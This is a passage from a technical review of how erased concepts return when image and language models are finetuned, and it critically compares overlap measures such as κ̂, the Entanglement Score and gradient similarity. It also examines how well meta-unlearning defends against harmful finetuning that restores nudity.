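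### Rebuilding a concept in other neurons

An older paper, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), shows relearning that doesn't just reverse the erasure. Lo and colleagues took language models finetuned to label names of people, places and organisations, ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to location names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a small language model, this reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.94 to 0.03. Two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.92.

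After retraining, more of the concept appeared in earlier layers than before it was erased, and some of the neurons that came to represent it had previously responded to similar words. Lo and colleagues measured this similarity by comparing word embeddings of the tokens that activated each neuron most before and after retraining. They suggest that these neurons were "primed" for relearning. Afterwards, the neurons often responded to a mixture of the old and new concepts.

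This is fairly direct evidence that a model can use neighbouring features to rebuild a concept. But the retraining data included location names, so the result doesn't show that neighbouring features alone can bring a concept back. The pruning may also have missed much of the concept in some models. In DistilGPT2, another small model, removing the location neurons lowered the F1 score only from 0.43 to 0.39, whereas removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22.

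### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations with the main observations, including some from earlier experiments. "Related content" is the explanation that a shared subject or shared visual features bring the target back, and "reversal" is the explanation that finetuning repairs the damage from the edit.

| Observation | Related content | Shared form | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
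| Cars and ships return after ESD when the finetuning images show mostly animals and plants | No | Yes, since the prompts shared wording | Yes |
| Celebrities barely return after UCE when the finetuning images show other celebrities | No | No | Yes, if UCE left little to repair |
| Authors' names return after same-form but not same-topic questions | No | Yes | Yes, if the same-form answers were more damaged |
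| Logical clauses return sooner when finetuning clauses share variables with them | Yes | No prediction | Only if shared weights guide the reversal |
| Models that never learned about the authors hardly learn them | No | Yes, since there is no suppressed name to restore | Yes |
| Pruned location names return in neurons that had served similar concepts | Yes | No prediction | No |

Reversal fits the most observations, but partly because it is so flexible. Without an independent measure of the damage, a strong return can be attributed to heavy damage and a weak one to light damage. Reversal also needs some form of overlap to explain why repairing one concept affects another. In the linear example with two weights, finetuning brought the target back only when the benign input had been damaged and also shared features with the target. Researchers who vary relatedness without accounting for damage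 could therefore miss the effect or attribute it to the wrong cause.

### An experiment that would separate them

Golf balls erased with ESD-u would be a good test case, because they return partly but not completely. Researchers could start each run from the same erased model and finetune it on one of several sets of equal size:

- golf clubs and driving ranges, which share the topic
- eggs and pearls, which share the appearance
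- oranges on golf tees, which share the composition
- piano keyboards, which share little of any of these

Every set would need the same image generator, caption style and number of training steps. A second version of each set could use the caption template from the test prompts, to measure the effect of wording separately.

Before finetuning, the researchers would measure how much each set overlaps with the target inside the model, using a measure chosen in advance, and how much the erasure damaged the model's ability to draw the pictures in that set. Some sets should have similar damage but different overlap, and others the reverse. If overlap matters, the model should relearn golf balls faster from high-overlap sets even when the damage is equal. If finetuning simply undoes the edit, the speed of relearning should depend on the damage, and overlap should make no further difference.

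Repeating the runs on a model that had never seen a golf ball would show how much a model can learn from the finetuning images alone. A detector would have to look for the ball, and the researchers would have to check that it doesn't respond to grass or other round white objects. They would also need more than the 100 images per test that George and colleagues used, because reliably detecting a difference between 40% and 50% takes about 400 images from each model. Each finetuning set would need several runs, since one run may bring the concept back sooner than another by chance.

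## How can the overlap between two concepts be measured?

Researchers have compared concepts by their text embeddings, the activations they produce inside the network, and the gradients of their losses. These measures can disagree about how much two concepts overlap. Some correlate with greater damage to neighbouring concepts or with harder unlearning, but there is little evidence on whether they predict relearning, and it comes from language models.

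### Similarity between text embeddings

The cheapest approach is to compare the vectors that the text encoder produces for two concepts. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The overlap between two concepts can be measured by the cosine similarity of the vectors that represent them. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The calculation needs no images and takes a fraction of a second.

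Even unrelated concepts can have a high cosine similarity if all the embeddings share a large component. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, almost entirely because of their first number. Without that number, their similarity is 0. To interpret a score, we therefore need to know how similar unrelated concepts are in the same encoder.

Text similarity can also miss visual similarities. An egg and a golf ball look alike, but their names appear in different kinds of sentences. Since most erasure methods edit the U-Net, erasure usually doesn't change the text embeddings.

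*You Can't Have It Both Ways* compares overlap in text encoders with overlap in the networks that draw the images, using a score, explained below, that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). In T5, one of FLUX's text encoders, the score was 0 for dogs, cats, horses, bears and castles at all four layers tested. Yet after ESD erased dogs from FLUX, the model drew related things only 35.6% as reliably as before, compared with 96.9% for unrelated things.

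The scores were zero because even the closest matches in T5 lay at 1.6 to 3 times the maximum distance for a neighbour, so the procedure found no neighbours to compare. The zeros don't mean that T5 represents these concepts as unrelated to everything else, since its closest match to "dog" was "puppy" and its closest match to "castle" was "palace". A looser cutoff might have given a different result.

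SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, shows the opposite mismatch. In the embeddings from its CLIP text encoders, nine of ten concepts, including "deer" and "truck", scored 1, and only "castle" scored 0. In the image network, horses scored 0.72, cars 0.68 and dogs 0.60, while the other seven concepts scored 0. The researchers caution that they averaged the two kinds of features differently, but the text scores predicted the image network's scores poorly.

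### Overlap between activations

The same paper defines overlap through the activations that prompts produce at one layer and one denoising step. The activations from all prompts whose images show a concept $c$ form its region, $\mathcal{R}_c$. Single points have no volume, so the definition extends the region to everything within a distance $\rho$ of it, written $\mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}$. The entanglement coefficient of a target $T$ is then

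$$\kappa(T,\rho)=\frac{\text{vol}\left(\mathcal{R}_T^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq T}\mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(\mathcal{R}_T^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

One measure of overlap is the share of the target concept's region that at least one other concept also occupies. Researchers introduced it to put a lower bound on the damage that strong erasure does to other concepts.

Computing volumes in a space with so many dimensions is impractical, so they estimate κ from samples. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimate κ̂ takes four steps:

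1. **Collect samples.** Generate images of each concept from the same 50 prompt templates, changing only the concept's name. Record the cross-attention output in the middle of the U-Net at step 25 of 50, and average it over the image so that each prompt gives one vector.
2. **Find neighbours.** Choose ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated controls. Average the vectors for each concept, then calculate the cosine distance between every pair of averages. A candidate counts as a neighbour if its distance from the target is below the 25th percentile of these distances.
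3. **Set the radius.** Use the median cosine distance between pairs of target samples.
4. **Count.** Find the share of target samples that have at least one neighbour sample within the radius.

With $S_c$ for the samples of concept $c$, $\mathcal{N}(T)$ for the target's neighbours and $d$ for cosine distance, the last step is

$$\hat\kappa(T)=\frac{1}{|S_T|}\sum_{a\in S_T}\mathbf{1}\left[\min_{c\in\mathcal{N}(T)}\;\min_{b\in S_c} d(a,b)\le\rho_T\right]$$

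where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

#### An example on a line

Suppose the activations are single numbers and we use ordinary distance. The target's samples are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the neighbour's are at 5, 6 and 7. The ten distances between pairs of target samples have a median of 2, so the radius is 2. Only the target samples at 3 and 4 are within 2 of a neighbour sample, so κ̂ = 2/5 = 0.4.

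If we swap the roles, the three distances within the new target are 1, 1 and 2, so the radius is 1. Only the sample at 5 is close enough to the other concept, and κ̂ falls to 1/3. The measure is asymmetric because the radius and the share both depend on which concept is the target.

It isn't obvious which direction matters more for relearning. The first score measures how much of the target lies near the neighbour. But when someone finetunes on the neighbour, we might also want to know how many of the finetuning images produce activations near the target, and the second score comes closer to measuring that.

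The example also shows that κ̂ can be larger than κ. With a radius of 2, the target's region runs from −2 to 6 and the neighbour's from 3 to 9. They share 3 of the target's 8 units, so κ is 0.375, while κ̂ is 0.4. The paper describes κ̂ as a lower bound because it leaves out concepts that aren't neighbours, but counting samples instead of measuring volume can make the estimate too high.

#### Values for ten concepts

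The researchers estimated κ̂ for ten concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Target | κ̂ | Some of its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky |
| Car | 0.83 | Sedan, hatchback, van |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, koala |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, donkey |
| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, tiger |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | Moth, dragonfly, swallowtail |
| Tree | 0.63 | Oak, pine, maple |
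| Fish | 0.52 | Salmon, trout, tuna |
| Snake | 0.37 | Cobra, python, boa |
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, cathedral |

Many of these neighbours are subtypes of the target concept. A labrador is a dog, so a model that has really lost "dog" arguably shouldn't draw labradors either. Some of the overlap is therefore with concepts that erasure might be expected to remove, rather than with separate concepts that it should keep.

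Scores for single neighbours are more useful than the combined score for studying relearning, because they measure how much of the target one finetuning concept would cover. Mares alone covered 78% of the horse samples, donkeys 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. All seven neighbours together covered 81%, only three percentage points more than mares alone, so the other six covered mostly the same samples as mares. Castle's six neighbours each covered between 5% and 12% of the castle samples.

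The shared templates affect what the score measures. Every horse sample has a counterpart with the same scene but a donkey instead. The horse sample counts as overlapping if changing the animal moves the activation no further than the typical distance between two horse prompts. If the templates described more varied scenes, the radius would probably grow and κ̂ could rise without any change to the model.

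On FLUX, the score does not separate related from unrelated concepts. FLUX has no cross-attention layer like Stable Diffusion's, so the researchers tried its joint text-and-image attention instead. Dogs scored 1.00 and castles 0.97, but aeroplanes scored 0.99 against teapots. The average activations for aeroplanes and teapots had a cosine distance of only 0.011, so a large shared component may have hidden their differences, as in the example of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). The researchers therefore treat the relation between κ and damage as untested in models of this type.

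#### How stable is κ̂?

The score depends on where and when the researchers record the activations. Across six layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.78 for cats and from 0 to 0.39 for castles. In one layer, castles scored higher than cats. Each layer's ranking of five concepts had a rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the middle layer's ranking. With only five concepts, a correlation of 0.80 still allows two pairs of adjacent concepts to swap places.

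The denoising step made little difference for the four animals, whose scores changed by at most 0.09 between steps 10 and 40. But the score for castles fell from 0.77 at step 10 to 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. Perhaps a castle and a palace are hard to tell apart while the image is still mostly noise.

The scores also don't carry over from one model to another. In SDXL, with the full list of candidates, castles scored higher than cats (0.72 versus 0.65), the reverse of their order in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

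Changing the cutoff for neighbours barely affected the results. Horses scored 0.81 with three to nine neighbours. The paper also reports 0.27 for castles with one to nine neighbours, but this can't be right if no single neighbour covers more than 12% of the castle samples.

With 50 samples, every score should be a multiple of 0.02, but 0.89, 0.81 and 0.27 are not. The published scores may come from more samples or from an average of several runs. If each came from 50 independent samples, a score of 0.81 would have a standard error of about 0.055, which is too large to rank horses, bears and cats reliably. The gap between the animals and castles is much larger than that error.

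Averaging over the image could have hidden small objects, but the measured overlap was also high for sunglasses (0.99) and eyes (0.97). The researchers tested only objects and body parts as targets, not artistic styles, individual people or harmful content, so they report no κ̂ for nudity and skin.

### Averages and spread

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured overlap in image classifiers by comparing the averages of two sets with the spread within each. They represented each example by its embedding in the classifier's second-to-last layer. If the spread $V$ of a set is the average squared distance of its examples from the set's own average, the Entanglement Score of a retain set $\mathcal{R}$ and a forget set $\mathcal{S}$ is

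$$\text{ES}=\frac{V_\mathcal{R}+V_\mathcal{S}}{\frac12\left(\|\mu_\mathcal{R}-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_\mathcal{S}-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

where $\mu_\mathcal{R}$ and $\mu_\mathcal{S}$ are the averages of the two sets and $\mu$ is the average of all the examples. The score is high when both sets are widely spread and their averages are close together. It has no upper limit.

For the points on the line, the averages are 2 and 6, and the overall average is 3.5. The spreads are 2 and 0.67, so the score is 2.67/4.25, about 0.63. The score is the same whichever set is forgotten.

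#### What the score predicted

Zhao and colleagues tested whether more entangled forget sets are harder to unlearn. They ranked the training images by distance from the overall average and built forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of that ranking. The images furthest from the average formed the low-entanglement set. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the low, medium and high sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

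One measure of unlearning success compares each unlearned classifier with one retrained without the forget set. It multiplies three terms, one each for the forget set, the retain set and a set of new test images. Each term is 1 minus the difference between the two classifiers' accuracies on that set, so a perfect match gives 1.

All the unlearning algorithms did worse when entanglement was high. SalUn and another method that trains on wrong labels did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a forgotten image and a retained one have similar embeddings, teaching the classifier the wrong label for the forgotten image also makes it mislabel the retained one.

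The more entangled sets also contained more memorised images, which a model classifies correctly mainly because it trained on them. On CIFAR-10, the average memorisation score rose from 0.08 in the low-entanglement set to 0.39 in the high-entanglement set. In a separate experiment, memorised images were harder for most algorithms to unlearn, so memorisation may partly explain why the more entangled sets were harder to unlearn. But it can't easily explain why SalUn and the other relabelling method did so badly on the entangled sets, because both did better on memorised images.

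#### When averages mislead

Two sets can have the same average without having any similar examples. The word "crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine. Suppose the samples for "crane" are at −10, −9, 9 and 10 on the line, and those for another concept are at −1, 0 and 1. Both averages are 0, so the Entanglement Score divides by zero, although samples from different concepts are at least 8 apart. The κ̂ procedure has the same problem, because the median distance within "crane" is 18.5, and with that radius every sample counts as overlapping.

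Something similar may have affected Zhao and colleagues' forget sets. Images far from the centre in many different directions can still average out to a point near it. On CIFAR-10, even the low-entanglement condition had a score of 310, which implies that the averages of the two sets were only about a tenth as far apart as a typical image is from its own set's average.

The researchers checked the Entanglement Score against maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions and should fall as entanglement rises. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.052 for the low-entanglement set to 0.028 for the high-entanglement set. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, it fell by less than 0.1%, so that result provides little support for the score.

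### Similarity between gradients

Gradient alignment can be turned into a score between −1 and 1 by dividing it by the lengths of both gradients:

$$\cos(\nabla\mathcal{L}_T,\nabla\mathcal{L}_D)=\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_T\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_D}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_T\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_D\|}$$

As before, $T$ is the target and $D$ is the finetuning data. Gao and colleagues measured gradients during meta-unlearning, but they did so to test a defence.

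Activation overlap is only part of gradient similarity. Consider one linear layer and one example from each concept. If $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the gradient of the weights is $\delta a^\top$. The score for the two examples is then

$$\cos(a_T,a_D)\cdot\cos(\delta_T,\delta_D)$$

The first factor compares the two examples' activations, and the second compares the changes in output that would lower each example's loss. If the activations have a similarity of 0.9, the gradient similarity can therefore be anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9, depending on how similar those output changes are.

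The earlier model with two weights shows how feature similarity and gradient similarity can differ. After the edit, benign input A had a feature similarity and a gradient similarity of 0.96 with the target. The benign input (0.8, −0.6) had a feature similarity of 0.28 but a gradient similarity of −0.28, because the edit had pushed its output in the opposite direction from the target's. The neighbour had a feature similarity of 0.8, but its gradient was zero because the edit had left its output unchanged.

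An intact neighbour can make the normalised score unstable. If the neighbour's output were off by 0.001, its gradient similarity with the target would be 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the direction of the error, even though the gradient would be too small to matter either way. Researchers should therefore also report the ordinary inner product, which shows how large the effect of a step would be.

A high score also has to be compared with the score for unrelated data, which may be almost as high. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* found that forget and retain gradients were almost parallel in the ordinary classifiers it tested. In a diffusion model, each gradient also depends on the random noise and timestep, so a reliable estimate has to average over many samples of both.

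Gradient similarity takes more computation than the other measures because it requires backward passes through the network and compares one number for every trained weight. But it can account for the erasure method and the weights that finetuning will change.

Yoon and colleagues come closest to testing whether gradient similarity predicts relearning. The same-form questions brought back more names, and their gradients were also closer to the target's. But the comparison covered only two kinds of finetuning data, so we can't tell from it how much faster relearning becomes as gradient similarity rises.

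### Entanglement in the source text

Shah, Hu and Le, in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured entanglement in language models without looking inside them. They built one graph from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. The graphs link people, places and other entities that appear together in the text. For a prompt $x$, their main score is

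$$\sum_{n\in N_x}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n,R)}$$

where $N_x$ is the set of entities named in the prompt, $\text{freq}(n)$ is the number of times the prompt names $n$, and $\text{hops}(n,R)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest central entity in the set $R$. A prompt that names one central character and one character a single link away scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85. Prompts that name more entities generally score higher.

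The score measures how well connected the forgotten facts are, including to one another, so it doesn't directly compare a target with a benign neighbour. It still shows that the effect of entanglement can depend on the unlearning method.

#### Opposite results for two methods

Shah and colleagues tested two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. WHP trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts to be forgotten. GA+KL uses gradient ascent on the text to be forgotten and penalises changes to the model's output on other text.

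Before unlearning, the models recalled facts better when the prompts were more entangled, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After WHP, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL, they were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP mainly suppresses the answers, while GA+KL does the most damage to facts that share parameters with many other forgotten facts.

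They then rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score. The table gives the average rate of factual recall before and after the change.

| Prompts | Change to the score | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entanglement | Raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High entanglement | Lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that entanglement causes the differences in recall. But the rewriting also changed the information in the prompts. One prompt originally mentioned only that Hermione had cast a spell to protect her friends in a battle. The new version named the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. A model could give a more factual answer by building on these details. After GA+KL, the extra names might instead make the answer less factual, because the model has learned to avoid text that contains them.

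The starting values also fit poorly with the negative correlation. After GA+KL, the models recalled more from the original high-entanglement prompts than from the low-entanglement ones (0.37 versus 0.13). Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average entanglement, and after GA+KL they produced more factual recall than direct questions in all eight combinations. The correlations compare prompts with the same kind of framing, which may partly explain the disagreement, but the sign of the relationship seems to depend on which prompts are compared.

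The experiment also measured only what the model could still recall after unlearning. It involved no further training, so it didn't test relearning, and facts the model couldn't recall might return quickly with finetuning.

### Which measures are suited to relearning?

The table compares the measures. It includes the string similarity that Yoon and colleagues used for wording.

| Measure | Cost | Symmetric | Depends on layer | Reflects the erasure method | Compared with |
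|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-embedding similarity | Very low | Yes | Yes | Only if the text encoder is edited | Overlap in the image network, and damage on FLUX |
| κ̂ | About 700 generated images per target | No | Yes, and on the denoising step | No | Damage to neighbours |
| Entanglement Score | One forward pass per example | Yes | Yes | No | Unlearning quality in classifiers |
| Gradient similarity | Backward passes on both datasets | Yes | Yes, on the weights included | Yes, if measured after erasure | Relearning from two kinds of data in language models |
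| String similarity | Very low | Yes | No | No | Relearning in language models |
| Co-mention score | Low once the graph exists | Not a comparison of two concepts | No | No | Recall after unlearning, without finetuning |

κ̂ and the Entanglement Score describe the original model, which makes them useful for choosing concepts before an erasure. But a score from the original model is the same for every erasure method, so it can't explain why finetuning restored the erased celebrities after ESD and not after UCE. Researchers could calculate κ̂ or the Entanglement Score again after erasure, but neither would show whether training on one concept pushes the other towards recovery.

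Gradient similarity, measured in the erased model, suits that question better, but it describes only the next small step and can change during finetuning. *Distance Is Not Enough* also related a score to relearning in language models, but that score describes the edit rather than the overlap between two concepts.

For the proposed golf-ball experiment, researchers could use single-neighbour activation scores from the original model to choose the finetuning sets. They could then measure each set's gradients in the erased model, on the weights they plan to finetune, and use the piano keyboards as a baseline.

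## Can related concepts be made to fail when the erased one is retrained?

Related concepts can perhaps be made to fail for a few training steps, but there is little evidence that this is what slows relearning. Gao and colleagues designed meta-unlearning so that harmful finetuning would damage related benign concepts, such as "woman", and leave the model less to rebuild nudity from. In their tests, models produced less nudity after finetuning with meta-unlearning than without it, but some of that difference existed before finetuning. The only direct evidence that related concepts fail is one noisy curve and one row of pictures.

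### Training against a simulated attack

An ordinary erasure loss depends only on the model's current behavior, and meta-unlearning adds a loss that depends on how the model would behave after finetuning. It adapts meta-learning, a way to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, to find weights from which the model relearns the erased concept badly.

The algorithm has an outer loop that changes the real model and an inner loop that simulates an attack on a copy:

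1. **Choose the starting weights.** With UCE and RECE, training starts from a model that the closed-form edit has already changed. With ESD and SDD, it starts from the original model, and the erasure takes place during the outer loop.
2. **Simulate harmful finetuning.** Draw some examples from the forget set, copy the current weights $\theta$, and train the copy on these examples for $M$ steps of size $\tau$. Call the resulting weights $\theta'$.
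3. **Score the attack.** Measure the copy's loss on the target, and how much its loss on the retain set has changed.
4. **Update the real model.** Change $\theta$, not the copy, so that the same attack would end with a higher loss on both. With ESD and SDD, the update also includes the ordinary erasure loss. Then discard the copy and repeat.

The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ balance the erasure loss against the meta objective. Training took 1,000 outer steps with ESD and 1,500 with SDD.

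Let $\mathcal{L}_T$ be the diffusion loss on the target examples and $\mathcal{L}_R$ the loss on the retain set. The meta objective, which the outer loop minimises, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}=-\mathcal{L}_T(\theta')-\zeta\,[\mathcal{L}_R(\theta')-\mathcal{L}_R(\theta)]$$

where $\zeta$ sets how much the damage to retained concepts counts. For a single inner step, $\theta'=\theta-\tau\nabla\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)$. Applying the first-order approximation used earlier for gradient alignment gives

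$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\approx-\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)+\tau\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\|^2+\tau\zeta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_R(\theta)$$

with an error of order $\tau^2$. Minimising the three terms has three effects:

- The first term raises the target's loss before anyone finetunes the model, which is simply more erasure.
- The second shrinks the target's gradient. A finetuning step lowers the target's loss by about $\tau$ times the squared length of this gradient, so halving the length cuts the improvement to a quarter.
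- The third pushes the gradient alignment between the target and the retain set below zero. A step that improves the target then makes the retained concepts worse, which Gao and colleagues call self-destruction.

Only the third term involves related concepts, so meta-unlearning could work well even if they played no part in relearning.

The second and third terms also conflict. Self-destruction needs a large target gradient that points in a direction harmful to the retain set, but the second term shrinks that gradient. The retain set's gradient must also be large. If a model already draws women as well as it can, its gradient for that concept is near zero, so a small step in any direction does almost no harm to first order.

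The inner step size $\tau$ also matters. The first term pushes the weights along the target's gradient, and the second pushes back about $2\tau h$ times as hard, where $h$ is the curvature of the target's loss in that direction. If $\tau$ were $10^{-5}$, the learning rate of the actual harmful finetuning in the tests, the curvature would have to reach 50,000 for the two terms to balance. With less curvature, the part of the objective that concerns the target would mostly erase it further.

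### How much nudity came back?

Gao and colleagues tested six erasure variants on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with and without the meta objective. ESD-u-1 and ESD-u-3 train the layers outside cross-attention, with the erasure strength $\eta$ set to 1 and 3 respectively, and ESD-f-3 trains the whole U-Net with $\eta=3$. The other three were SDD, UCE and RECE.

For the simulated attacks, Stable Diffusion generated images from the prompt "nudity". For the actual finetuning, another model, FLUX.1, generated three sets:

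- a varied harmful set, from five prompts for naked women
- a single-prompt harmful set, from "bare woman"
- a clean set, from prompts for a dog, a cat, a desk, a house and a tree

After up to 300 steps of finetuning, each model generated images from test prompts associated with nudity. The nudity score is the share of these images in which a detector found nudity, and it was 97.2% for the original model. The published scores are all multiples of 1/142, so each probably comes from 142 images. A score near 45% would then have a standard error of about four percentage points.

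The first table shows scores for the varied harmful set, with the plain erased model's score before the slash and the meta-unlearned model's score after it.

| Method | Before | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 8.5 | 21.8 / 13.4 | 30.3 / 23.9 | 34.5 / 26.1 |
| ESD-u-3 | 3.5 / 0.0 | 26.8 / 3.5 | 38.7 / 19.0 | 36.6 / 26.8 | 33.8 / 26.8 |
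| ESD-f-3 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 2.1 | 56.3 / 26.1 | 60.6 / 38.0 | 55.6 / 33.1 |
| SDD | 1.4 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 20.4 | 57.0 / 45.1 | 52.1 / 42.3 | 54.2 / 48.6 |
| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 36.6 / 24.7 | 44.4 / 28.2 | 47.9 / 30.3 | 36.6 / 25.4 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 16.2 / 7.0 | 19.7 / 10.6 | 22.5 / 15.5 | 22.5 / 13.4 |

The second table gives scores for the other two sets in the same format.

| Method | Single prompt, 100 steps | Single prompt, 300 steps | Clean, 100 steps | Clean, 300 steps |
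|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 24.7 / 12.7 | 53.5 / 38.0 | 13.4 / 2.1 | 14.8 / 4.2 |
| ESD-u-3 | 28.2 / 18.3 | 35.9 / 26.1 | 4.9 / 2.8 | 6.3 / 2.8 |
| ESD-f-3 | 51.4 / 18.3 | 59.9 / 35.9 | 16.9 / 4.9 | 14.8 / 5.6 |
| SDD | 50.7 / 28.2 | 53.5 / 35.2 | 16.2 / 5.6 | 18.3 / 7.8 |
| UCE | 34.5 / 19.0 | 57.8 / 43.0 | 25.4 / 5.6 | 26.8 / 4.2 |
| RECE | 14.8 / 8.5 | 22.5 / 15.5 | 9.9 / 5.6 | 7.8 / 5.6 |

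The meta-unlearned model had the lower score in all 72 comparisons after finetuning, including those at checkpoints not shown in the second table. The comparisons are not independent, because later checkpoints continue the same runs, but such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of erasure method mattered about as much as the meta objective. After 100 steps on the varied harmful set, plain RECE scored 19.7%, lower than the meta-unlearned versions of SDD, UCE and ESD-f-3.

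Nudity also returned after finetuning on the clean set, which shows no people. With SDD, the score rose from 1.4% to 18.3%, so the finetuning pictures don't need to resemble the target. Meta-unlearning reduced this return too, although it had only simulated harmful finetuning. This may be because gradient alignment is symmetric. If a step towards nudity harms the retained concepts, then a small step that improves the retained concepts also moves the model away from nudity. A more thorough initial erasure could also reduce the return.

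### A better start or slower relearning?

A meta-unlearned model can end up with less nudity because it starts with less or because it relearns more slowly. To separate the two, the next table shows how many percentage points the nudity score rose on the varied harmful set.

| Method | Plain, 100 steps | Meta, 100 steps | Plain, 300 steps | Meta, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 28.2 | 26.1 |
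| ESD-u-3 | 35.2 | 19.0 | 30.3 | 26.8 |
| ESD-f-3 | 50.0 | 26.1 | 49.3 | 33.1 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 45.1 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| UCE | 27.5 | 26.8 | 19.7 | 23.9 |
| RECE | 14.8 | 6.3 | 17.6 | 9.2 |

With UCE, almost all of the meta objective's benefit was a lower score before harmful finetuning began. The meta-unlearned model started 15.5 points below the plain one and was 16.2 points below it after 100 steps. By 300 steps, its score had risen more than the plain model's. The results on the single-prompt set were similar, with both models' scores rising 17.6 points after 100 steps. With ESD-u-1, the meta objective also added little on the varied set beyond a lower starting score.

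ESD-f-3 looks quite different. Its score rose by 50 points in 100 steps without the meta objective and by 26.1 points with it. The difference was already as large after 50 steps, when the plain model scored 32.4% and the meta-unlearned one 2.1%. Two other measures of unsafe content gave the same general result. One of them, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, flagged 39.4% of the plain model's images after 50 harmful steps and 8.5% of the meta-unlearned model's. By 300 steps, the figures were 57.8% and 43.7%.

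But the nudity score can also rise slowly from zero because the model started further from producing nude images. Two models that both produce none may differ in how far they are from producing the first one. If the meta objective increased that distance for ESD-f-3, the score would stay low for the first 50 steps even if each step undid as much of the erasure as before. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare models that start with the same loss on the target as well as the same nudity score.

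RECE provides the fairest comparison because the starting scores of its two versions differed by only one image. After 100 steps of harmful retraining, the plain version scored 19.7% and the meta-unlearned one 10.6%, and the difference was still 9.2 points after 300 steps. This is better evidence of slower relearning than the larger difference for ESD-f-3. But it doesn't show that related concepts were responsible, since a smaller gradient on the target could have slowed relearning by itself.

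#### Tests of the settings

Gao and colleagues varied the optimizer, the number of inner steps, and the balance between the erasure loss and the meta objective, but not $\zeta$. Setting $\zeta$ to zero would remove only self-destruction from the objective, so it is the most important missing test of the claim about related concepts.

Tests of ESD-u-1 with three different ratios of $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_2$ raise doubts about the meta objective. Before finetuning, the three versions scored 6.3%, 7.0% and 6.3%, and the plain model scored 6.3%, so none of them had the better starting score that appears in the main results. After harmful finetuning, they scored between 21.1% and 22.5%, compared with 21.8% for the plain model after 100 steps on the varied set. If this finetuning also lasted 100 steps, the meta objective had almost no effect here.

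Simulating a longer attack didn't help either. In the first-order formula, taking $M$ inner steps has the same effect as multiplying $\tau$ by $M$, which gives more weight to the terms that should slow relearning, so we would have expected more steps to lower the score after harmful finetuning. With ESD-u-3, the score instead rose from 26.8% with one inner step to 28.2% with three and 32.4% with five. The increase from one step to five is only eight images and may be chance.

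Changing the optimizer made little difference. ESD-u-3 scored 26.8% with plain gradient descent, 26.1% with momentum and 25.4% with Adam. This would be reassuring if the optimizer being changed was the attacker's, because Adam rescales each update according to recent gradients and an attacker might use it to compensate for a small gradient.

### Do the related concepts really fail?

The direct evidence for self-destruction comes from two observations Gao and colleagues made of models erased with UCE, one during meta-unlearning and one during harmful finetuning. UCE was the variant whose score rose about as fast with the meta objective as without it.

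Over 100 steps of meta-unlearning, the gradient alignment between nudity and a related concept fluctuated a lot from step to step, but a regression line through it sloped downwards. Alignment was measured as the inner product of the normalised gradients, with only the first cross-attention layer being trained.

This is what the third term should do, but self-destruction happens only if the alignment becomes negative over all the weights that finetuning changes. A negative value in the first layer could be outweighed by positive values elsewhere. The size of the damage also depends on the gradients' lengths, which normalising removes. The researchers measured alignment during meta-unlearning, so the curve can't show whether the gradients still opposed each other after an attacker had taken a few finetuning steps.

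For the second observation, the researchers finetuned the meta-unlearned model on the single-prompt harmful set and generated images for the word "woman" during the first 12 steps. After one step, the image had no human features. Women reappeared over the following steps, although the image quality stayed fairly low.

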